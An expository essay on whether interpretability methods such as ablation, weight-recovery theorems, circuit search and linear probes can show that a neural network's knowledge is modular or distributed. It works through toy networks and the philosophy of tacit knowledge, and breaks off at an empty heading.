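# Can interpretability methods tell whether a neural network's knowledge is modular or distributed?

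## Modular and distributed knowledge, and what it takes to identify either

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large collection of numbers called weights. A language model may have billions of them. A training procedure adjusts the weights until the program's outputs are mostly right. People don't set the values by hand, and they can't tell what the network has learned by looking at them. For example, a language model will continue the words "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". Something in its weights accounts for that, and interpretability is the field of AI research that tries to find out what.

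A piece of knowledge is modular if the network keeps it in a dedicated part, which an engineer could remove or alter while the rest went on working as before. It is distributed if the network spreads it over many weights that also serve other purposes. The difference matters to anyone who wants to correct one fact in a model or remove one dangerous skill. Observing a model's behaviour may not reveal which arrangement it has, because both can produce exactly the same outputs.

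Here, "knowledge" means whatever in a trained network enables it to get a given fact, skill or domain right. The word implies nothing about belief or consciousness.

### Parts of a network, and ways to interfere with them

Each layer of a neural network takes in a list of numbers, multiplies it by a table of weights and usually passes each result through a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The output is a list of numbers called the layer's activations, and each position in that list is a neuron, or unit. The weights stay fixed after training, while the activations change with the input. A layer's activations can be treated as a point in a space with one axis per neuron. A direction in that space is a fixed mixture of neurons, and a subspace is the set of all points reachable from the origin by moving along one or more directions.

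Most language models are transformers, in which successive layers read from a shared list of activations, the residual stream, and add their results back to it. Some layers move information from one word to another. Others, the multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), transform the information at each word separately. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a circuit as a subgraph of this computation, meaning a set of components and connections that jointly contribute to some behaviour.

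Researchers can read and overwrite any activation in an artificial network while it runs, which is a great advantage over studying a brain. They mainly use two operations. Ablation removes a component's contribution by setting it to zero, to its average, or to the value it takes on some other input. Activation patching copies activations from one run into another to see what effect they have. Suppose a researcher runs a model on "The Colosseum is in", copies some activations into a run on "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the answer changes from "Paris" to "Rome". Then the copied activations carried enough of the difference between the two prompts to switch the answer.

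### Two theories of the same hundred sentences

Long before transformers existed, philosophers of language recognised that different internal mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. Quine (1970), in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, imagined two Danish schools that teach boys English from different grammars, one in the style of the old Latin grammarians and the other from the linguist Otto Jespersen's streamlined system. If the two grammars generate exactly the same English sentences, the boys end up sounding alike. Both grammars fit every boy's speech, since fitting only requires a true description, but each guides only the half who learned it, because "guiding is a matter of cause and effect".

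Unlike the schoolboys, native speakers mostly can't recite the rules of their grammar. Noam Chomsky and his followers nevertheless held that one of the equivalent grammars is the right one, because speakers have it implicitly in mind. Quine didn't rule this out, but he asked what would count as evidence for it. If two grammars generate the same sentences, testing which sentences speakers accept can't favour either, so evidence for the claim has to come from something else that speakers are disposed to do. Asking them which grammar is right doesn't help either. Suppose one grammar divides a sentence ABC into AB and C, and its rival divides it into A and BC. A speaker asked which division is real has no better idea than the linguist of what would make an answer correct.

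That last point applies almost unchanged to neural networks. An investigator can look inside a network and so has more data than Quine's linguist had, but can't use the extra data to choose between theories until someone explains which internal facts would favour one over another. The British philosopher Gareth Evans proposed an answer in 1981, and Martin Davies made it more precise over the following decade.

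Evans used a tiny language with ten names and ten predicates, which combine to make a hundred sentences. For example, the name "a" stands for John and the predicate "F" means bald. One theory of this language lists a hundred axioms, each giving the meaning of one sentence. Another has twenty axioms, one for each name and predicate, and derives the meaning of each sentence from its words. (The rule for combining a name with a predicate can be part of the predicate axioms or a separate twenty-first principle.) Both theories assign the same meaning to every sentence, so we can't tell from a speaker's understanding of all hundred which theory describes the speaker's internal workings.

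Two speakers who are indistinguishable while healthy can differ after injury or instruction. If the list is the right description, losing one axiom removes one sentence and leaves 99. If the word-by-word theory is right, losing the axiom for "a" removes all ten sentences about John and leaves 90. Losing the axioms for both "a" and "F" removes nineteen, because the two groups overlap in the sentence about John being bald. No loss of whole axioms from the word-by-word theory can remove exactly one sentence. Similarly, a speaker who learns an eleventh name can understand ten new sentences at once if the word-by-word theory is right, but needs ten separate lessons if the list is.

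Davies drew a general criterion from this, and in a 1989 article he applied it to neural networks. A system has tacit knowledge of a theory, as opposed to merely behaving in line with it, when the causes in the system mirror the steps in the theory. Wherever the theory uses a single axiom to reach several conclusions, the system must contain a single state that does causal work in all the corresponding cases. For the word-by-word theory that means one common cause behind the ten sentences about John. For the list it means a hundred separate causes. The system need not contain any written-out version of the axiom, which is why the criterion is of any use for networks at all. (Davies doubted that networks could satisfy it; Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that language models can.)

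The same pattern of losses can have different causes. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020) recounts an example from Davies, in which a speaker stores the list's hundred entries in a ten-by-ten grid of memory cells. The cells depend on two types of nutrient, delivered so that a failed supply line knocks out a whole row or column. If the line serving the ten sentences about John fails, the speaker loses them all together, exactly as if a single axiom for "a" had gone missing. But this speaker has no such axiom, and the sentences are lost together only because their cells share a supply line.

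The same can happen in a network. If many facts pass through one component, the network will lose all of them when a researcher ablates it, whether or not it stores any of them. Davies's remedy was to look at revision as well as loss. Suppose "a" comes to stand for Jack instead of John. With a common axiom, one change updates ten sentences; in the grid, someone has to rewrite ten cells, and adjusting the nutrients won't do it. This is a better test because it depends on what the system stores and not just on what keeps it running, but it may not be perfect. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* raises the possibility that revision has its own version of the nutrient problem. We could imagine, for example, a mechanism that copies any change in one cell to the rest of its row, though one might fairly reply that the row would then have a common cause after all.

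Davies also distinguished levels at which something can be modular. A theory is modular if it has separate axioms for separate matters. The processing is modular if separate causal states correspond to those axioms, and the physical system is modular if those states occupy separate pieces of hardware or tissue. The divisions at one level need not match those at another. Two routines in a computer program can be independent and still run on the same chip, with no part of the chip dedicated to either. In the nutrient example, the physical supply is divided by word, whereas the stored theory is organised by sentence. Davies places the units and connections of a neural network somewhere between processing and physiology, so a finding about units does not automatically show whether the other levels are modular.

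Whether knowledge counts as modular or distributed can also depend on the scale at which it is examined. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), who did much to establish the idea of distributed representation, argued that it is compatible with the evidence that different brain regions do different jobs. On their view, a system still needs many modules to represent completely different kinds of thing at once, and the distributed representations occur inside those modules. A network might likewise spread its knowledge of each French verb over a thousand neurons that play no part in its knowledge of chemistry.

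### The same output from a rotated layer

A network small enough to work through by hand shows most clearly how much the level of description matters. Suppose a linear network has two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs, and copies its inputs to its outputs. In the simple version, each hidden unit holds one input, so the inputs (4, 2) produce hidden activations (4, 2) and outputs (4, 2).

A rotated version of the network turns the pair of inputs by 45 degrees before storing it, and turns it back at the output. For the inputs 4 and 2, its hidden units hold (4 − 2)/√2, about 1.41, and (4 + 2)/√2, about 4.24. The output weights recover the original numbers: (1.41 + 4.24)/√2 = 4, and (4.24 − 1.41)/√2 = 2. Researchers call the two networks functionally equivalent because they give the same output for every input, regardless of how they work internally.

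When unit 1 is set to zero, the two networks give different outputs. The plain network returns (0, 2), losing the 4 but keeping the 2. The rotated network returns (3, 3), so both numbers are wrong. Someone who tested only single units would conclude that the rotated network has mixed the two numbers inseparably.

That conclusion would be premature, because the first input still has its own direction in the rotated network. Raising that input by 1 raises both hidden units by 0.71, so the direction is made up of both units in equal parts. The activations have a component of length 4 along this direction. Subtracting it takes 2.83 from each unit and leaves −1.41 and 1.41, from which the output weights compute (0, 2), the same result the plain network gave.

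| Deletion | Plain network | Rotated network |
|---|---|---|
| None | (4, 2) | (4, 2) |
| Unit 1 | (0, 2) | (3, 3) |
| Unit 2 | (4, 0) | (1, −1) |
| Direction that carries the first input | (0, 2) | (0, 2) |
| Direction that carries the second input | (4, 0) | (4, 0) |

The plain network has unit-level modularity, meaning that different pieces of knowledge occupy disjoint sets of neurons. The rotated network has only subspace-level modularity, in which the pieces occupy separate directions of activation space but each direction may involve every neuron. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, extend these notions to a hierarchy of three levels. At the strictest level, reordering the neurons must be enough to separate the functions. The second level allows any rotation. The third and most permissive allows any invertible linear map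 whose distortion stays within a set bound, so the directions need not be at right angles. To test a candidate separation, they change to the new coordinates, set one block of them to zero, and change back, as in the example.

Rotations of this kind are possible in large language models as well as toy networks. *QuaRot* (2024), a method for running language models on low-precision arithmetic, relies on a theorem that one can rotate the activations passing between a transformer's blocks and adjust the weights to match without changing the model's output. An appendix to *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) shows why. A block multiplies its input x by a matrix W_in, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by W_out. If x is replaced with Qx, where Q is a rotation, and W_in with W_in Qᵀ, the product is still W_in x because QᵀQ is the identity,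 so the nonlinear function receives the same input as before. Replacing W_out with Q W_out then rotates the block's result for the next block. LayerNorm, a rescaling step in many transformers, breaks this equivalence because it subtracts the average activation, which singles out one direction (the one in which all units move together) from the rest.

Where the rotation cancels, a language model has infinitely many counterparts that answer every prompt identically but whose residual-stream neurons behave quite differently. A neuron-by-neuron survey of the residual stream therefore partly reflects an arbitrary choice of axes. Inside the MLPs, a rotation just before the nonlinear function would not cancel, because the function acts on each neuron separately. If both toy networks included a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, the plain network would still return (2, 4) for the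 inputs (2, 4). In the rotated network, unit 1 would have held −1.41, which the function replaces with 0, so the output would be (3, 3). Barez and colleagues describe the axes of such a layer as a privileged basis, in which it at least makes sense to ask what an individual neuron does. Neurons there don't necessarily have a single role, though, and many respond strongly to several concepts with no evident connection.

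Saha and colleagues looked for this kind of hidden separation in recurrent networks (networks that feed their activations back into themselves over time) with 256 units, each trained on eleven simple tasks from neuroscience. They compared two tasks: Anti, which requires pointing away from a stimulus, and DM1, which requires reporting the stronger of two stimuli. For each level of the hierarchy, they searched for two subspaces, each holding enough information on its own for one of the tasks. They then ablated each subspace in turn. Their score is the smaller of the two intended drops in accuracy minus the larger of the two unintended drops, with a minimum of zero. It approaches 1 when each ablation destroys performance on the intended task and leaves the other task intact, a pattern known as a double dissociation.

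When the experimenters assigned whole neurons to tasks, networks that used the nonlinear function softplus scored 0.59 and networks that used tanh scored 0.00, consistent with an earlier conclusion that the tanh networks have no modular structure. Searching for a better assignment of neurons raised the tanh score only to 0.08. Describing the same networks in different coordinates raised it more, to 0.37 with a rotation and 0.47 with a general linear map.

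These middling scores show a real but partial separation, and they depend on how good the search was. In the softplus networks, the best rotation found scored 0.73 and the best linear map found scored only 0.70. Every rotation is a linear map, so the search over linear maps could have scored at least 0.73. It may have fallen short because it was designed to find subspaces that suffice for a task, not to maximize the score. A high score is good evidence that separable parts exist, but a low score may only mean that nobody has found them yet. This makes the claim that knowledge is "distributed all the way down" much harder to support than the claim that it is modular.

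### What would settle the matter

An explanation is identifiable when the evidence, together with stated assumptions, rules out every other explanation. Suppose a researcher studying the toy network sees only its inputs and outputs, and assumes that the hidden layer holds some rotation of the inputs. Every angle from 0 to 360 degrees fits the data, so the data do not narrow down the angle. If the researcher then deletes unit 1 once, on the inputs (4, 2), and observes the output (0, 2), only 0 and 180 degrees remain possible. These two angles differ only in the sign of the activations.

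The assumption about rotations helped rule out some candidates. If we allow any invertible linear layer instead, some of them become possible again, such as a network whose hidden activations are ten times as large and whose output weights are a tenth of the size. But in all of them, each hidden unit still carries exactly one input. This is encouraging, because we can tell whether the network's knowledge is modular without identifying its weights.

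Statisticians and machine-learning theorists describe the problem similarly. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) explains in an appendix that a definition of identifiability specifies an equivalence class, the set of transformations that can be applied to a model's internal factors while keeping its probability distributions equivalent. Narrowing this class generally requires stronger assumptions. For example, assuming that each input has its own hidden unit would rule out all but four angles without any experiment, but it would also presuppose the answer to whether the network is modular.

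Distributed knowledge can also be non-modular, with no separable part at the stated level. Suppose a network outputs both the sum of its inputs and twice the sum, and computes both from the same two hidden units. With inputs 4 and 2, it returns 6 and 12. Deleting any direction of the hidden layer changes both outputs in the same proportion, because both depend on the same combination of activations. No rotation or other linear map will therefore yield a deletion that damages only one of them. Being spread over many units doesn't show whether knowledge is modular, since the rotated network also spreads everything over both its units but still separates cleanly at the level of subspaces.

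Whether knowledge counts as modular depends not only on the level of description but also on how the knowledge is divided, whether by individual fact, rule, subject domain or task. This second choice gets less attention than it should. Evans's language shows why it matters. If its hundred meanings are divided by sentence, the list is modular, because one can delete "John is bald" and nothing else, but the word-by-word theory is not. If they are divided by name, both are modular, because one can also remove everything about John from the list by deleting ten entries. Whether a part can be removed is a separate question from whether it has a single common cause, and Davies's criterion concerns the common cause.

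A language model's knowledge can be divided in more ways. All its knowledge of chemistry might sit in a subspace that a researcher could delete without harming its French, even if no single chemistry fact had its own removable part. Tasks are also awkward units of knowledge because they overlap. The networks of Saha and colleagues learned both DM1 and a task that requires the same comparison of two stimuli but with a delay between them, so it also needs working memory. If the network uses one comparison mechanism for both tasks, disabling DM1 would probably disable the delayed version too, though the comparison might still be separable from the memory.

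## What input-output behaviour can establish

Users of a commercial language model can usually see only its inputs and outputs. How much these reveal about modularity depends on how much of the model's behaviour an observer has seen and what they already know about the system. They may have a finite sample of its answers. They may know its output for every possible input, but not what sort of system produces it. Or they may also know its architecture, meaning the number of layers, the number of units in each layer and the nonlinear function the units apply. In this last case, mathematicians can prove much more than one might expect.

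### From a sample to a whole function

A finite sample of a model's inputs and outputs doesn't determine how it will respond to new inputs. A model that answers a thousand addition problems correctly may have one routine for addition, or it may have memorised a thousand sums. New problems can rule out a table of those thousand sums, but a larger table would fit the new answers too. Also, if an input position was zero in every example, the weights applied to it could have any value without affecting the observed answers.

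Knowing the whole function tells us how the system will answer new problems, but not what mechanism produces the answers. Quine's two grammars agreed on every sentence even though their rules differed. Assuming that the system is a neural network helps only a little, because, as *Exploring the Complexity of Deep Neural Networks through Functional Equivalence* (2023) points out, networks with different architectures can compute the same function. For example, adding a unit whose output isn't used changes the architecture but not the function. The strongest results come from fixing the type of network and excluding certain wasteful arrangements of weights.

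### When behaviour fixes the weights

Some changes to a network's weights never affect its output. Reordering the units in a layer has no effect if their connections move with them. If the network uses ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, rescaling a unit can also leave the output unchanged. Suppose a unit multiplies its input by 2, subtracts 1, applies ReLU and passes the result on with a weight of 3. Given the input 4, it computes 2 × 4 − 1 = 7 and contributes 3 × 7 = 21 to the next layer. If we multiply the 2 and the 1 by 10 and divide the 3 by 10, the unit computes 20 × 4 − 10 = 70 and still contributes 0.3 × 70 = 21. Given the input 0, both versions compute a negative number, which ReLU turns into 0, so neither contributes anything.

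Any positive factor c works, because ReLU(cz) = c · ReLU(z). A negative factor would turn the 7 into a negative number, which ReLU would set to zero. With tanh, an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1, rescaling changes the network's output but sign flips don't. Since tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), reversing the sign of every weight into and out of a unit, along with its bias (the constant added to its input), leaves the inputs to the next layer unchanged.

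These changes, known as symmetries, do not affect modularity, because none of them mixes one unit with another. In the example, deleting the unit takes away the same 21 in either version. So if a network's function fixes its weights up to such symmetries, it also fixes which units one can remove and what each removal would damage. An observer could then build any network of the right type that computes the same function and try every ablation on that copy.

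Hecht-Nielsen asked in 1990 when two networks compute the same function. For tanh networks with one hidden layer, Sussmann showed in 1992 that the function fixes the weights, up to reordering and sign flips, if no smaller network computes it. Fefferman and Markel announced a result for any number of layers in *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net From Its Output*, and Fefferman (1994) gave the full proof in *Reconstructing a neural net from its output*. Under their theorem, the function also fixes the number of layers and units, so an observer doesn't need to know them in advance. The theorem requires that no weight or bias is zero, that no two biases in a layer have the same absolute value, and that the ratio between one unit's weights to two units in the next layer is not a fraction with a small denominator. Weights drawn at random will almost certainly meet these conditions.

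The proof extends the network's function to complex numbers. Tanh is smooth for real inputs but goes to infinity at certain evenly spaced complex inputs. For a unit in the first hidden layer, the spacing between these points gives the size of its incoming weight, since a larger weight brings them closer together. The corresponding points for the next layer crowd together without limit around each of them. The number of levels of crowding gives the number of layers, and the spacings give the weights, one layer at a time. This method can't be used in practice, because finitely many measured outputs don't determine the function's values at complex inputs.

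ReLU networks allow a more practical approach. Their output is made of flat pieces that meet at creases, and each crease marks the inputs at which some unit switches on or off. A first-layer unit makes a straight crease, while a later unit's crease bends wherever it crosses an earlier unit's crease, by an amount that depends on the weight between the two units. In *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, Rolnick and Körding (2019) use this in an algorithm that finds creases by searching along lines through input space for changes in slope. It assigns the creases that continue straight to the first layer and follows the others to their bends.

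The method provably recovers the architecture and the hidden layers' weights, up to reordering and rescaling, for all but a negligible set of the networks that meet two conditions. Neighbouring linear pieces must have different slopes, and the creases of any two connected units must cross. In experiments on small networks, including some trained to classify handwritten digits, the method recovered first-layer weights very accurately. In two-layer networks, it sometimes missed a small fraction of the second-layer weights. A finite number of queries can therefore be enough if the experimenter chooses them and knows that the network is a plain ReLU network. The outputs must also be exact, since adding noise defeats the method.

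Phuong and Lampert (2020), in *Functional vs. Parametric Equivalence of ReLU Networks*, studied ReLU networks with a single output whose layers never get wider from input to output. For every such architecture, they constructed a network whose function determines its weights up to reordering and rescaling, at least among "general" networks, a class that excludes only degenerate cases. Reordering and rescaling are therefore the only changes to the weights that preserve the function of every network with that architecture. But a particular network may have other symmetries, so the result does not show that every network's function determines its weights to this extent.

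### Hidden symmetries that change what a unit does

These additional symmetries turn out to be common. Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023), in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, proved that if no layer is narrower than the input, a substantial set of weight settings has only the ordinary symmetries. They also described several ways in which others arise. A unit may never switch on, for instance, so small changes to its weights do nothing. Or two units in consecutive layers may never be active together, in which case the weight between them has no effect on the output. (It could start to matter if someone intervened and made both active at once, which no amount of watching would reveal.)

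To estimate how often this happens, they drew 5,000 random weight settings for each of several architectures and counted the independent ways in which small changes to the weights could alter the function. A network with the maximum count probably has no hidden symmetries. Among networks of depth 4, 25% reached the maximum when the input and hidden layers had 5 units each, and 66% did when they had 15. At depth 6, the figures were 1% and 5%. These networks were untrained and tiny, so the percentages don't apply to language models, but the fall with depth is discouraging. The improvement with width offers little reassurance, because it disappeared when only the hidden layers were widened and the number of inputs stayed at 5.

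Some hidden symmetries do affect modularity. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) describes one that reverses the side on which a unit switches on and compensates through units that are always on. For example, suppose a layer receives a number x that is never negative, perhaps because it comes from an earlier ReLU unit. Networks A and B each have two hidden units and two outputs.

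| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | ReLU(x − 1) | ReLU(1 − x) |
| Unit 2 | ReLU(x) | ReLU(x) |
| Output 1 | unit 1 | unit 1 + unit 2 − 1 |
| Output 2 | unit 2 | unit 2 |
| Outputs for x = 3 | (2, 3) | (2, 3) |
| Outputs for x = 0.5 | (0, 0.5) | (0, 0.5) |
| Outputs for x = 3 without unit 2 | (2, 0) | (−1, 0) |

The two networks have the same architecture and give the same outputs for every x they can receive. In network A, each unit contributes to one output. In network B, deleting unit 2 damages both outputs, so deleting units can't remove the second output without damaging the first. Perfect knowledge of a network's behaviour and architecture therefore doesn't always settle whether it has unit-level modularity. A general linear change of coordinates still separates the outputs in network B. If the sum of the units is one coordinate and unit 2 is the other, setting the second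 coordinate to zero while holding the sum fixed gives (2, 0), as in network A.

Gegenfurtner and colleagues completely describe the symmetries of one family of three-layer ReLU networks, those with a "bottleneck" architecture, again leaving out degenerate weight settings. They also give an efficient algorithm for deciding whether two such networks compute the same function. Finally, they construct networks in which the weights of each pair of consecutive layers are identifiable on their own but the weights of the whole network are not, so working layer by layer can give the wrong answer about the whole network.

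### Why oversized networks escape

The weight-recovery theorems exclude redundancy because it allows different weights to produce the same output. Some assume that no smaller network computes the same function, and others rule out zeros and coincidences among the weights. Suppose two identical copies replace the unit that contributed 3 × 7 = 21. Their total contribution is still 21 as long as their outgoing weights add up to 3, but the effect of deleting one copy depends on how the weight is split. With weights of 1.5 and 1.5, each copy contributes 10.5, and deleting one halves the total. With weights of 5 and −2, the copies contribute 35 and −14. Deleting the second would raise the total from 21 to 35, and someone might conclude that its job was to suppress the answer.

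Exact duplicates are vanishingly rare among random weight settings, but the theorems may still fail to cover many trained networks, because training doesn't choose weights at random and a large network often has many more units than its task requires. Near-duplicate units are also a problem in practice. The exact function may distinguish them in principle, but the difference in output could be too small to measure. The theorems also don't cover transformers, which have additional symmetries such as the rotations of the residual stream described earlier.

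### Elephants in the hidden layer

Linear networks have even more freedom, because no nonlinear function fixes their axes. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) analyses linear networks with one hidden layer, whose output is W₂W₁x. As in the rotated network, W₂ can undo a change of coordinates made by W₁, but here the change can stretch and skew the hidden activations as well as rotate them. The network may have further freedom if its hidden layer carries information that the task doesn't require.

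In one example from Braun and colleagues, a network had to assign items to their places in a hierarchy of categories. They found weights that solved the task perfectly while the hidden activations for the items, plotted as points, formed the shape of an elephant. Neuroscientists often compare the activations for different stimuli to infer how a brain or network organises its knowledge. For this network, that comparison would have shown the elephant shape instead of the hierarchy.

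A ReLU network's activations can change substantially without changing how it classifies its training data. Researchers trained a network with 1,024 hidden units to classify handwritten digits, then adjusted it until the activations for 1,024 images resembled a picture of two elephants. The network still assigned every training image to the same class as before. This is weaker than functional equivalence, since the exact outputs could change. But the researchers also scrambled the pattern of similarities among its activations using only changes that preserve the function exactly, such as duplicating units and adding idle ones.

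In a two-layer linear network, robustness to noise in the weights can rule out arbitrary hidden representations. Good performance on new data and robustness to input noise can't, because both depend only on the product of the weight matrices, W₂W₁. For example, take two networks with one input, one hidden unit and one output. The first has weights of 2 and 2, and the second has weights of 40 and 0.1, so both multiply their input by 4. If noise adds 0.1 to every weight, the first network multiplies its input by 2.1 × 2.1 = 4.41 and the second by 40.1 × 0.2 = 8.02. Braun and colleagues proved that the linear networks least sensitive to such noise all have the same pattern of similarities between their hidden activations, and that the training data alone determine this pattern.

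Training may favour robust solutions of this kind, and if it does, elephants should be rare in practice. But observing the outputs of a finished network can't establish this assumption about training. Even if the assumption holds, it leaves unit-level modularity open, because the most robust solutions can still have any rotation.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that networks can also come to differ internally without anyone deliberately scrambling them. The paper studies networks that draw pictures. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre and returns the pixel's colour, so one picture shows the network's entire behaviour. Each hidden unit's response can also be drawn as a picture.

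One of the networks Kumar and colleagues studied draws a skull. It came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images by choosing the ones they liked from a set of 15, while an evolutionary algorithm altered the networks that drew them. Kumar and colleagues rewrote the skull network in standard layers without changing what it computed. They then trained a second network with the same architecture, starting from random weights, to draw the same skull. They used stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual method of reducing errors through many small adjustments to the weights. The second network's image looks identical to the original.

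The two networks look very different inside. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in an early layer and persists, and distinct units correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the SGD network, the symmetry appears only at the output, after 12 layers that look like disorganised patchwork. Changing some individual weights in the evolved network opened the mouth or made the skull wink, while every such change in the SGD network produced a meaningless distortion.

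Kumar and colleagues call the second arrangement a fractured entangled representation. "Fractured" means that the network has several mechanisms where one would do, such as one for each side of the skull. "Entangled" means that things that should be independent interfere with each other. In the terms of the previous section, a fractured network lacks Davies's common cause and an entangled one lacks modularity. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) interprets the hypothesis as a gap between observation and intervention, in which two representations cannot be told apart by observation but differ under intervention.

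The SGD network might be tidy in different coordinates, like the rotated network. Kumar and colleagues argue that a simple rotation is unlikely to explain its units, which contain fine-grained patterns with little resemblance to a skull. They also redrew the activations along their principal components (the directions in which the activations vary most) and varied the weights in random directions, and the disorder remained. These results make a tidy set of coordinates less plausible but don't rule it out. Principal components need not be the directions that separate functions, and the random changes show only that most changes to the weights are disruptive. A targeted search like the one by Saha and colleagues might still find a clean separation.

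Scale is a bigger concern, because each network learned only one picture. A network that had to draw thousands of skulls might learn that skulls are symmetric. Kumar and colleagues accept that more data, a late reorganisation during training or a different architecture could each help. The skull is best treated as an existence proof that two networks with the same architecture can draw the same picture while organising their knowledge differently, and that ordinary training can produce the messier of the two.

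### Subcircuits that all give the right answers

The same difficulty arises within a single network when researchers look for the circuit behind some behaviour. A candidate circuit, or subcircuit, is observationally faithful over a set of inputs if it gives the same output as the full network for each of them. Subcircuits other than the right one may also pass this test, even over a wide set of inputs.

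Exclusive-or is a simple test case. The network receives two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should output 1 only when exactly one of them is 1. A network with two hidden layers of two tanh units each can learn this, and is small enough that every subcircuit can be checked. Several subcircuits answer all four cases correctly, and many of these use different units, so they aren't trimmed versions of one another. Adding noise to the inputs makes all of them sometimes disagree with the full network, but doesn't clearly show which of the best two matches it more closely. Stretching an input such as (0, 1) to (0, 10), far outside the training data, doesn't identify a best subcircuit either.

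The full network in that test learned from noisy examples. When the training examples have almost no noise, the subcircuits differ more, but their ranking depends on the test. One subcircuit withstands noise better, and another does better on stretched inputs. Some subcircuits are more accurate than the full network under certain kinds of noise, so agreeing with the network is a different standard from giving the right answer.

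These subcircuits compute slightly different functions, so part of the problem is that researchers have no agreed way to score a subcircuit that nearly matches the network. But when a network is redundant, its outputs may not distinguish between candidate subcircuits at all. Suppose a network answers yes whenever a total is positive, and two identical routes each contribute half of that total. Each half has the same sign as the total, so either route alone gives the network's answer for every possible input. Testing more inputs couldn't show that one route is the real mechanism and the other is not. In this case neither route alone is the mechanism, because the network adds the two together.

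### What errors and learning can suggest

Behaviour can still be evidence for some structures over others. Kumar and colleagues found that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, correctly added up 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three attempts, but got the total wrong in all three attempts when the items were 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. They call this clear evidence that the model used different neural algorithms in the two contexts.

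That seems too strong, even apart from the small number of trials. The result does suggest that the model didn't process the two questions in exactly the same way. But a single addition routine would also fail on the animals if an earlier step had passed it the wrong numbers. Shared errors are ambiguous too. If a model made the same odd mistake with pencils and geese, a common routine would be a natural explanation, but two separate routines could have learned the mistake from the same training data.

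Watching networks learn can reveal differences that don't show in their finished behaviour. For example, the two chains that multiply by 4 respond differently to one step of gradient descent towards multiplying by 5, on the input 1 with a step size of 0.01. The weights of the first chain go from 2 and 2 to 2.02 and 2.02, so it now multiplies by about 4.08. Those of the second go from 40 and 0.1 to 40.001 and 0.5, so it multiplies by about 20. But the chains differ only by a rescaling, which has no bearing on modularity, so a difference in how two networks learn need not reflect a difference in how they organise their knowledge.

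Transfer is more informative, as it was for Evans's speaker, who learned one name and understood ten new sentences. Kumar and colleagues suggest that if a model used separate modules for arithmetic in calculus and in physics, a better method learned in calculus wouldn't carry over to physics. Transfer would therefore be evidence for a shared mechanism. A failure to transfer would be harder to interpret, since the model might have one arithmetic routine but have learned to use the new method only when a question looks like calculus.

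Evidence from forgetting is similarly lopsided. If a model loses its French while learning chemistry, the two probably share some weights, although the training may have disturbed weights throughout the network. If it keeps its French, that is only weak evidence that the two are stored separately. Braun and colleagues point out that many configurations of weights implement the same function, so a network can preserve an old skill while the weights behind it change.

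The order of learning can also provide a clue. In the ancestry of the Picbreeder skull, symmetry appeared between the 20th and 36th iterations, before anything like a face, and later images inherited it. The SGD network was trained directly on the skull image, and may have learned its two sides separately because it had no symmetry to build on. This explanation is plausible, but the two networks also differed in their learning algorithm and in whether people guided the search. Kumar and colleagues cite an earlier experiment that used the same evolutionary algorithm to reproduce Picbreeder images as fixed targets. The resulting networks were more bloated than the originals, which suggests that the open-ended search mattered more than the algorithm.

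If a language model learned the same fact at different times for different question formats, that would hint that it stores more than one copy. It is harder to interpret a model that stops making a mistake. GPT-4, the successor to GPT-3, added up the animals correctly, but it may have learned a single procedure for counting anything, or it may have kept several and been trained enough on each.

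## What probes of activations can establish

Researchers with access to a network's activations can check what information they contain, usually with a probe, a small classifier that takes activations as its input. Probes take little compute and are often very accurate. But even if a probe can tell biology questions from law questions, this doesn't show that the network has a part for biology.

### How a linear probe works

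To build such a probe, a researcher runs the model on many questions about each subject and saves the activations from one layer, without changing the model's weights. A linear probe multiplies each neuron's activation by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and classifies the question as biology if the total is positive. The researcher fits the probe's weights on some of the questions and measures its accuracy on the rest.

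High probe accuracy shows that the layer contains the information in a form that a weighted sum can extract, but the network may not use it. Suppose the toy network that copies its two inputs also had a third input, held in a third hidden unit whose output weights were zero. A probe could recover the third input perfectly, even though deleting that unit would not change the network's output.

A probe's accuracy is also weak evidence about whether a network has separate parts. A probe does equally well on the plain and rotated networks, because it can combine the rotated units just as the output weights do. Linear probes can estimate numbers as well as choose between classes, so two of them could recover both outputs of the network that computes a sum and twice the sum, although no deletion separates those outputs.

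A probe gives more information about where a network represents a feature if it can use only a few neurons. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, trained such probes for more than 100 features of text in seven language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They found neurons in the middle layers that seemed dedicated to a single feature of the wider context, whereas early layers represented many features with combinations of neurons. But a probe for one feature won't detect a neuron's other roles.

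### What the probe learns by itself

A powerful enough probe can learn a task that the network never learned. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this problem on ELMo, a 2018 language model. They trained probes to label words with 45 part-of-speech tags, such as noun and verb. For comparison, they created a control task by giving every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that "dog" might count as an adverb wherever it appeared. A probe can succeed at the control task only by recognising individual words and memorising their tags.

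A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so memorisation may explain much more of its success on the real tags. Judging layers by the gap between the two scores can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the gap was wider on the second (31.4 points against 26.0).

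Random labels aren't a sufficient control when the classes come from different collections of text. If biology questions come from one exam and law questions from another, a probe might succeed by recognising the examiners' style. *Excess Separability* (2026) recommends also training the best possible classifier on surface differences between the collections.

### Removing what the probe found

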